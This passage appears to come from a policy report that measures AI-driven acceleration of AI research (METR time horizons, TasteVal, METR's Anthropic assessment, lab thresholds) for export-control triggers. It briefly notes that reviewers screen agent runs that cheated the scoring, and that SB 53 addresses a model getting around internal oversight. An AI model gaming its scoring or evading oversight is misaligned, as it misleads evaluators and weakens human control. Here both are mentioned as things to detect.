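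These gains are real but look smaller than the increase in Anthropic's line count. If researchers used to code for half of an eight-hour day, eight times as much equally demanding code would represent 32 hours of hand coding on an average day. On three-quarters of the days in Epoch's data, the estimate was under 12 hours. The comparison is loose because the companies differ and the Codex engineers may also have written code that isn't public. The highest of the three models' estimates was also typically 2.5 times the lowest. But Epoch treats its figures as an upper bound on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

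A surge in code may also come with a drop in quality, which is harder to check. If a firm ordered its developers to double their output with AI, and pull requests doubled without a rise in the share the firm later reverted, that would be evidence against the idea that the extra code was mostly broken. It would be weaker evidence that the code was valuable, because firms revert changes that cause trouble and tend to leave useless ones alone. The order would also give developers a reason to split their work into more pull requests, and a government trigger based on code output might do the same.

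Anthropic says that human review became a new bottleneck as its staff produced more code, and it now has Claude check every proposed change first. In a test on past changes, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. Automated review could relieve the bottleneck, but people would then read even less of the code they merge.

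Another possible check is to compare code with finished software. If a hypothetical company's developers wrote three times as much code but released only a third more software, β in Kwa's formula would be about a quarter instead of a half. Eight times the code would then give an uplift of 1.7 and an overall speedup of 1.3.

Software releases differ from research results, so even a measured figure of this kind couldn't simply replace Kwa's. Design, testing or marketing can delay a release, whereas a researcher can use a rough script as soon as it runs. But research has its own delays that faster coding doesn't shorten, such as waiting for chips to run an experiment and deciding what the result means.

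## Tests of the research work AI can do unaided

Researchers can test directly whether AI can run an experiment and interpret the results. They give a model a research task, leave it to work alone, and compare its score with those of skilled people working under the same conditions.

*RE-Bench*, an early test of this kind by Wijk, Lin and colleagues, compared AI agents with human experts on seven machine-learning tasks, such as making a low-level program run faster on an AI chip. The 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. The agents were built on OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the agents.

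### How METR computes a time horizon

METR measures AI models by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The horizon reflects the difficulty of the tasks rather than the AI's working time, and agents that succeed are typically several times faster than people.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. An agent then attempts every task six times, and reviewers check for runs that cheated the scoring. Finally, METR fits a curve for the chance of success:

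chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and k describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is eight hours and k is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks. If k is instead 0.5, it reaches 80% only on half-hour tasks. Two models with the same horizon can therefore differ greatly in reliability.

The hired professionals are new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. Someone who knew the project would often be quicker. The tasks are self-contained, and a program can score them. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result.

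### The November 2026 update

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of about four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, about 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's latest results, reported in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), show horizons doubling about every 3.6 months and public models reaching up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes the newest models' reach as about a working week, but 27 hours is closer to three and a half working days.

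Even specialists have underestimated this pace. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026. By March, she considered the year's software forecasts much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

METR also says that capabilities are getting harder to measure. To estimate a model's time horizon, it needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes, and it has been running out of tasks that models fail. METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January. A month later, Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, so the confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. At the current doubling time, that range covers more than a year of progress. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. By May, METR was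 warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Longer tasks help, but measuring how long they take people is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can take a month away from their jobs. Human completion times are therefore guessed more often for long tasks than for short ones, as Cotra notes, and these guesses matter most for the newest models.

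*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, tested how much such errors matter by adding the uncertainty in the human times to METR's calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, but this possible bias remains untested.

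In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questioned whether multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor always adds the same difficulty for AI. A reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 models found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two and 30 minutes of human time, then rises steadily, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The progress from GPT-4 to o1 falls mostly in the easy stretch, which makes it look larger on METR's chart than it was. Today's models are far past that stretch, so it can't explain the recent doublings of their time horizons.

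### Real research tasks at OpenAI

METR has to choose tasks it can score. In a November 2026 report subtitled *The jagged frontier*, OpenAI instead estimated how often its agents finished work its researchers had delegated, without anyone stepping in. The first two rows below give the success rates reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The other two rows are rough calculations made by fitting METR's curve to those rates, using the geometric midpoint of each range of task lengths.

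| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied length at 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Implied length at 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The last row comes from extending the curve to tasks far shorter than those in the data, so its exact values are not very trustworthy. But it is plausible that agents became much better at long tasks while staying unreliable on short ones. The 50% figure for October is only about a twelfth of METR's figure of 27 hours.

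Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues from the same data that the best-known AI forecasts are badly wrong. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart at an 80% success rate are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap comes from the extrapolation, which puts the best models at 26.7 hours with 80% success in September, whereas METR later measured 27 hours with only 50% success.

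A large gap remains without the extrapolation, and differences between the tasks explain some of it. If OpenAI's time estimates assume researchers who know the project, a two-hour job at OpenAI might take one of METR's newcomers much longer. Researchers may also delegate jobs that nobody could finish as described, in which case even a perfect agent would fall short of 100%. The trend is also uncertain, because OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October. Some of the measured improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate. They may equally have started delegating harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the agents' actual improvement.

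Researchers rely heavily on agents despite the failures. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. The heaviest users reached $23,000, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months' access to frontier agents. If output rises in proportion to staff, and the alternative is no agents at all, this answer implies that agents multiply output by about 1.7. That is far below the fourfold gain Anthropic's staff reported, though both answers are hypothetical.

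### Why uneven success matters

OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. If a project needed one task of each kind, and success on one didn't affect the chance of success on the other, agents would finish the project unaided about 20% of the time.

People can step in when agents fail, but that takes time. Suppose each task would take a person three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and a failed attempt is worthless. If agents succeed 79% of the time, a person spends an average of 1.1 hours per task checking attempts and redoing failures. If they succeed 25% of the time, the average is 2.75 hours. A project with one task of each kind then takes 3.9 hours of human time instead of six, so it goes about 1.5 times as fast, even though AI speeds up the first task by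 a factor of 2.7. Failed attempts are often partly useful, so this example understates how much AI helps with the second task. But as OpenAI warned in September, bottlenecks mean that overall progress will probably not keep pace with such measures.

Uneven success across stages can also cause research to speed up suddenly. If one stage holds back all the others, improving that stage alone could make research much faster while barely changing the average success rate. A government that tracked only the average would miss the change.

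Research judgement may be such a stage. OpenAI's researchers still criticised their agents' judgement in interviews, and credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said Codex had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Tests of research judgement

Most tests of AI research score ideas and code together, so a model can do well on its programming alone. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the two. It defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. It sets the problem in advance and tests the other two skills.

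The model under test describes an experiment in words. A second AI, the same in every run, writes the code, runs it on one Nvidia H100 chip and reports the results. The first model then designs the next experiment, and can continue until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed. The eight tasks include choosing training data, training small language models and making a model resist malicious prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task. They had the same coding AI and budgets as the models, but no AI help designing or interpreting experiments. The best attempt on each task became the standard.

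Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best expert, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. If the expert needed all 40 hours of chip time to reach a given score, a model this efficient would need about 17. This saves time on the same chip but does not necessarily reduce the number of chips needed, because every experiment after the first can build on earlier results. If compute for experiments is the main bottleneck in AI research, choosing experiments better is one of the few ways that AI labour could ease it.

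This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the new trend into an existing forecasting model, the probability that better taste alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call the substitution naive, and their own data are a reason for caution. Newer models reach a good result much sooner, but their final scores relative to the experts, ignoring the compute used, have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration.

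Models do worse when the goal is less clear. In METR's November tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also trailed people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. The test doesn't check which proposal would have succeeded, so a model that disagreed with the experts could still be right. Even so, the results suggest that AI can outperform experts at choosing experiments when someone has set the problem and feedback comes within hours,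 but is weaker at deciding what is worth studying.

### Capability tests as a trigger

These tests can give earlier warning than any other measure, because a laboratory can't hand research to a model before the model is able to do it. They are also quick compared with the pace of AI progress. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and at the current pace, the length of tasks that models can complete grows by less than 10% in that time.

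Outsiders can also test a rival's models, though they can't survey its staff or count its code. METR has measured models from DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and Moonshot, and TasteVal included Moonshot's Kimi K3. Running the same test on both countries' best models every few months would show whether the gap was growing. Open weights make this easier because testers can choose who hosts the model, and METR needs a host that won't retain its private tasks. If Chinese companies stop releasing their best models, American testers will lose much of their access.

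A threshold would be harder to set. If a government chose a horizon of 40 hours, models now at 27 hours would cross it in about two months. But if the human times were off by a factor of 2.3, the crossing would shift by more than four months in either direction. A threshold on the doubling time would be less sensitive to such errors, but the choice of score would matter more. The same TasteVal runs show a sharp acceleration in compute efficiency and none in final scores, so whether the trigger fired could depend on which measure the rule used.

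A rule that names a particular set of tasks could become useless within months as models saturate it, which nearly happened to METR's older collection. Letting testers add harder tasks would address this, but it would also give them some control over when the trigger fires. They would need to measure how long people take on the new tasks before models could complete them.

High scores also show only what AI could do. A laboratory might lack the chips to run enough copies of a capable model, or its researchers might spend most of the time they save checking the model's work. Public tests also begin only when a company releases a model, and by then the company's researchers may have used that model, or a better one, for months.

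## The measured pace of AI progress inside laboratories

If AI speeds up AI research, a laboratory's models should improve faster than they used to. Measuring that improvement directly avoids having to estimate progress from hours saved or lines of code, and it can include unreleased models. But capability has no natural unit, and models may also improve faster for other reasons, such as more chips or a new training method.

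### Algorithmic progress and scale

A laboratory can build a better model by training it with more computing power or by using the same computing power better. Researchers combine these in a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic progress is growth in algorithmic efficiency. Anthropic sometimes calls individual advances "compute multipliers", according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). A technique that halves the computing power needed for a given result is worth as much as doubling the number of chips.

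Outsiders estimate algorithmic progress by collecting models of different ages and comparing how much computing power each needed to reach the same performance. They often measure performance by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each word that came next. If p is always one in eight, the perplexity is 8, as if the model were guessing among eight equally likely words, so lower is better. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) used scores of this kind for models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. At that rate, efficiency grows about 2.8 times a year. Cunningham and colleagues list later estimates that include 3.5 and ten times a year.

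A single yearly figure for efficiency gains is accurate only if a technique is worth the same at every scale, which is often untrue. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Small experiments and published results together accounted for less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the gain the team could explain came from the switch to the transformer, whose advantage over the previous design grows with computing power. Some of the gain that researchers had credited to better algorithms therefore came from running them on more chips.

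When a technique's benefits depend on scale, a rival with fewer chips gains less from stealing or rediscovering it. This strengthens the case for withholding chips and makes a leaked secret less damaging.

Analysts also disagree about what drove the fast progress since 2024. *METR Time Horizons* reports the philosopher Toby Ord's view that the main driver was inference scaling, or letting a model use more computing power while it answers. If Ord is right, progress should soon return to its earlier pace, though Ryan Greenblatt disputes this. Even a temporary burst would leave a large gain. If time horizons doubled every 3.5 months instead of every seven for two years, they would end up about ten times as long as they would have at the slower pace.

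### What a capabilities index does

A capabilities index, such as Epoch AI's, combines many benchmarks into one score. In the usual method, each model has a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and the two are linked by a curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The constant a describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability C equals a benchmark's difficulty D should score 50%. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results at once. Researchers can then compare two models that never took the same test by using other models that took both tests, and they can add harder benchmarks as models approach the maximum score on the old ones.

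The zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. A ten-point gain always represents the same change in the odds of success, but nobody has shown that it takes the same amount of research or is equally valuable at every level. "Twice as fast" means twice as many points a year, and a different scale could give a different multiple.

The index also becomes noisier as models approach perfect scores on its benchmarks. Under its formula, a rise from 97% to 98% on a benchmark implies about ten times the capability gain of a rise from 50% to 51%, so a few wrongly marked questions can look like real progress.

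### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside measurement of a laboratory's pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark results, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free access to Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse data.

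Anthropic could refuse individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR did receive the models' benchmark scores and the date each model became available to most employees, which is more useful than the release date for studying research speed.

METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, to compare AI progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

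| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Anthropic's progress was 1.9 times as fast as before. The statistical interval understates the uncertainty, because changing only the analysis can move the estimate from almost no acceleration to almost a tripling of the rate. Including other developers lowers the estimate, which METR says may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

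Public models alone give weaker evidence that the rate of progress has changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks they could be consistent with a single jump at Mythos and an unchanged rate of progress, but that the internal models rule this out. The internal models also raised the estimate from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document to 1.9.

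Both explanations may be partly right. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits the data well. The distinction matters because a jump happens once, whereas a higher rate adds to the lead for as long as it lasts.

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Researchers described "signs of life", early indications that such contributions might come soon. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

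Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR lists things it saw but could not describe, such as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. A government relying on the public version would have to trust METR's judgement.

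Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, and it creates a problem for any trigger that depends on public proof. Evidence detailed enough to show why a laboratory has sped up could help its rivals speed up too, which would raise the catch-up rate.

METR disclosed several other limits. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. One METR employee received a job offer from Anthropic during discussions with the company and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the employee's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

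### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but says this estimate is very uncertain. It thinks other factors had more influence in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Progress is now 1.9 times as fast as it was before. If the 80% refers to AI's share of the added speed, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than double.

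METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change in pace. Training compute was already growing before October 2025, and the earlier pace reflected that growth. Compute could therefore explain the change only if its growth had also changed, and METR had Anthropic's internal figures to check whether it had.

Cotra estimates how much AI must be helping researchers from a doubling in the pace of progress. Training compute kept growing at the same rate, so all the extra progress must come from better software. If software and training compute used to contribute equally, software must now improve three times as fast. If software used to contribute twice as much as compute, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra therefore puts the software speedup at roughly 2.5 to 3 times, but uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's part in it.

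If labour and experiments matter equally to software progress, researcher uplift must equal the square of the software speedup, so doubling or tripling the pace requires an uplift of about 4 to 9. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so uplift must keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly guesses that the required uplift is now about 10, and Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12.

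These figures are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. Kwa's central estimate from Anthropic's code was an uplift of about 2.5, and OpenAI's staff survey implied about 1.7. Kwa's data ended in mid-2026 and OpenAI is a different company, so part of the gap may be real growth in uplift at Anthropic. But the gap would also appear if something other than AI labour had caused much of the acceleration.

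Research compute may explain part of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. Counting that increase separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. For example, if AI doubles researchers' output and the company also doubles research compute beyond its earlier trend, the pace of software progress doubles under Greenblatt's exponents. AI labour alone would have made progress 1.46 times as fast, so it explains 46% of the gain.

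Tadepalli infers what Anthropic did from what it had reason to do, which is weaker evidence than internal records. But METR's statement about training compute doesn't answer the argument, since a laboratory can use far more compute for experiments without training larger models. The disagreement is also partly about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic added chips because AI had made experiments more valuable, AI was still the reason for the speedup from those chips. Either way, the split between AI tools and chips matters for denial, because a rival that copied Anthropic's tools but lacked the extra chips would get only part of the speedup.

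Another possible explanation is that Anthropic's acceleration was a delayed version of OpenAI's. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models did not show a similar doubling until late 2025, after which Anthropic caught up and took the lead. Each company sped up once, so the industry's best models are not improving at four times the original rate. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI agents, which were too weak at the time, so nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's should have a different explanation.

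This fits METR's view that other factors mattered more in late 2025. It is less convincing as a full explanation, because Anthropic had released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, eight months before the company's acceleration began. The argument works only if Anthropic scaled up that kind of training later. METR may have seen evidence that settles the question, but its reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration are redacted.

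One company's acceleration can differ from the country's, because a national lead depends on the best American model, whoever makes it. If Anthropic doubles its pace and merely replaces OpenAI in the lead, the pace of America's best models need not have doubled. Revenue shows the same effect. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Total growth can accelerate because Anthropic makes up more of the total, even if neither company grows faster.

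### Whether the acceleration compounds

According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic's scores rose roughly linearly before late 2025, then faster but still roughly linearly afterwards. A compounding loop should eventually make the line curve upwards. One year of noisy scores could hide a slight curve, so the data neither show compounding nor rule it out.

Davidson had earlier argued that scarce compute need not prevent an intelligence explosion. Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) divides the loop into three links. Better models must add research labour, more labour must add research effort, and more effort must produce better models. Davidson considers METR's findings strong evidence for the first link, since a moderate rise in capability seems to have added a great deal of labour.

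The evidence about effort is more limited. Davidson thinks METR's findings refute the strictest bottleneck views, because progress sped up when growth in labour accelerated but growth in compute did not. That conclusion is weaker if Tadepalli is right about research compute. Davidson also accepts that compute could become a bottleneck at higher speeds, and that progress could slow if the best new algorithms appear only at larger scales.

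Davidson's view of the last link changes only slightly. Any part of the acceleration that came from better training methods rather than extra effort suggests that progress was easier than people thought. Davidson now expects full automation of AI research much sooner, but is only moderately more confident that it would lead to an explosion, and says it "still could go either way".

A rough calculation gives a similar answer. By dprkay's reading of METR's graph, Anthropic's scores now rise by about 29 points a year. Staff reported an uplift of about 4 in March 2026 and, informally, about 12 by early November. At that rate, scores would have risen about 18 points between the two reports. Uplift therefore grew by roughly 6% per point, just below the 7% to 15% that the loop would need to sustain itself in Cunningham and colleagues' model. The two staff figures answer different questions and both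 may be too high, so this result is only a reason to collect better data.

### A factor of just under two

Anthropic's assessment was already close to a doubling before METR published its findings. The company's August 2026 risk report, which covered February to July, described a significant speedup from AI that still fell short of a doubling, as Brinsa reports. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low" but was noticeably less confident in it. One reason, according to Benzinga (2026), is that the company's most concrete tests of research tasks had begun to saturate.

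The private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was slightly below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

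In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed what it called the company's early warning threshold.

The threshold appears in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing risks from its own models. In Cotra's paraphrase of the version that took effect in July 2026, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the change is plausibly due to AI rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. In early November, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already met it.

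In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed from its current models. The filing came nearly four months after the models that METR thought might have crossed the threshold, and no measurement changed abruptly in that time. An indicator at 1.97, with an uncertainty far larger than 0.03, cannot show whether a company is above or below 2, so the timing depended on how Anthropic chose to interpret its evidence.

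The word "expect" makes the threshold more useful as a warning, because the company doesn't have to wait for a year of data. It also makes the decision depend on a forecast that outsiders cannot easily check. Forecasts in this field have recently been too low as well as too high. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### What the companies have promised to do

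OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also written thresholds for research automation. The table uses the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| Threshold | What has to happen | Baseline | Duration | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | Fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much | None given; an expected doubling is enough | Early warning for the company's risk assessment |
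| OpenAI, High | A model helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | The same researchers in 2024 | None given | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time | Progress in 2024 | Several months, for the speed test | Halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
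| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI use leads to progress "substantially accelerating" | Historical rates | None given | Stronger protection of model weights |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do the work of any Google team improving AI, at similar cost | Google's own teams | None given | Still stronger protection |

These thresholds are far apart. A company whose pace of progress had doubled would meet Anthropic's threshold but reach only two-fifths of the speed in OpenAI's Critical level. Google DeepMind's threshold doesn't specify a multiple, so two people could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a company had crossed it.

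The choice of baseline matters as much as the size of the multiple. A laboratory gaining 28 points a year on Epoch AI's index would be progressing twice as fast as the best models have since late 2024, but nearly five times as fast as non-reasoning models. Anthropic uses the fastest sustained rate as its baseline, which avoids one that is too easy to beat, although people can still disagree about when AI began to contribute much. For OpenAI, 2024 is an awkward baseline because the company's pace roughly doubled during that year.

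None of these documents commits a government to act or requires the company to ask for tighter export controls. Some of their consequences would still have some of the same effect as denial, because a company that tightens security when it reaches a threshold also slows rivals' efforts to catch up. But a halt in development would shrink the lead, unless the rival slowed too.

Each company can also rewrite its thresholds, and it decides whether it has crossed them. That may be tolerable for rules about a company's own safeguards, but a state that tied chip exports to one of these thresholds would give a private company influence over its foreign policy. The state would need to write the definition into its own law.

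### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise these limits over time. A laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

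Perplexity has advantages as a measure of AI progress inside laboratories. Testers can calculate it on any text, including private text that no laboratory has trained on, without timing human experts or marking answers. It also tends to improve smoothly with effective compute, whereas scores on a particular task can stay flat for a long time and then jump.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

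In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success, which can make it much better at programming or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text. If a limit applied only to text prediction, a laboratory that had reached it could keep improving its models through reinforcement learning. The fast progress since 2024 came largely with reasoning models, which rely on this kind of training, so perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, could miss a large part of the acceleration that a trigger is meant to detect.

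A laboratory could game the measure by releasing a model that predicts text slightly worse than it could, because a worse score would make the limit easier to meet. Even honestly reported perplexities per unit are not directly comparable, because models divide text into units of different sizes. Testers would have to convert them to a common basis, such as error per character.

OpenAI proposed using perplexity to pace laboratories that agree to limits, and it suits that purpose better than deciding when to deny advanced AI to rival states. American testers could calculate the perplexity of an open-weight Chinese model without its developer's help. But perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so they would not learn whether the developer's research was speeding up or how much of that research AI was doing.

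## What governments can see of research automation

A laboratory's host government, an allied government and a rival government might each want to follow the automation of AI research there. To use this automation as a trigger for denial, Washington has to judge as a host whether American laboratories are speeding up, and as a rival whether Chinese laboratories are doing the same. Denial also works poorly without allies. The most advanced chipmaking machines, for example, come from the Netherlands.

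The table gives the easiest way for each government to obtain each measure. "Law or agreement" means a government could require the company to share the figure or persuade it to, though the government may not be doing so today. "Hidden" means even a successful spy might find nothing. The last column covers what the US government could learn about a Chinese laboratory.

| Measure | Host government | Allied government | Rival government |
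|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher uplift | Law or agreement | Agreement | Hidden |
| AI's share of code | Public headline figures; law or agreement for the records | Public headline figures; agreement for the records | Intelligence |
| Tests of unaided work | Public for released models; law or agreement for others | Public for released models; agreement for others | Public for released models; intelligence for others |
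| Pace of progress | Public for released models; law or agreement for others | Public for released models; agreement for others | Public for released models; intelligence for others |
| Research compute | Law or agreement | Agreement | Public estimates of total compute; intelligence for the share used in research |

American companies already survey their staff about uplift, so the host government could ask for the answers. Anthropic has already shared its survey questions and some results of its internal monitoring with METR, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. An ally would also need the company's consent. A rival can't survey the staff of a foreign laboratory, and it could steal survey results only if the laboratory had run a survey itself.

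Several American companies have published the share of their code that AI writes, but only someone with the underlying records can check what they counted. A spy who copied a Chinese laboratory's records could make a similar count. Anyone can test released models and track their scores over time, though this evidence comes late. A company's accounts and the records of the software that assigns jobs to its chips show how much compute goes to research. The host government could demand both sets of records, but an allied government would mostly have to ask for them.

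### What American laboratories have to disclose

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, comes closest to requiring American laboratories to report on research automation, because it covers models that only a company's own staff use. Before using such a model extensively, a large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it assesses and reduces the risks. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that these include the risk of a model getting around internal oversight. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

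However, SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, so a laboratory that doubled its pace of research but judged the risk of catastrophe to be low could send a summary that never mentions the pace. The summaries also go to the state government, while the federal government sets export controls. California may pass reports of critical safety incidents to the federal government, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), but faster research does not count as such an incident.

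Companies may redact trade secrets from the documents they publish. They must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted versions for five years, according to the policy site PolicyRisk. An investigator could use those versions to work out what a company had known, but by then it would be too late for them to serve as a trigger.

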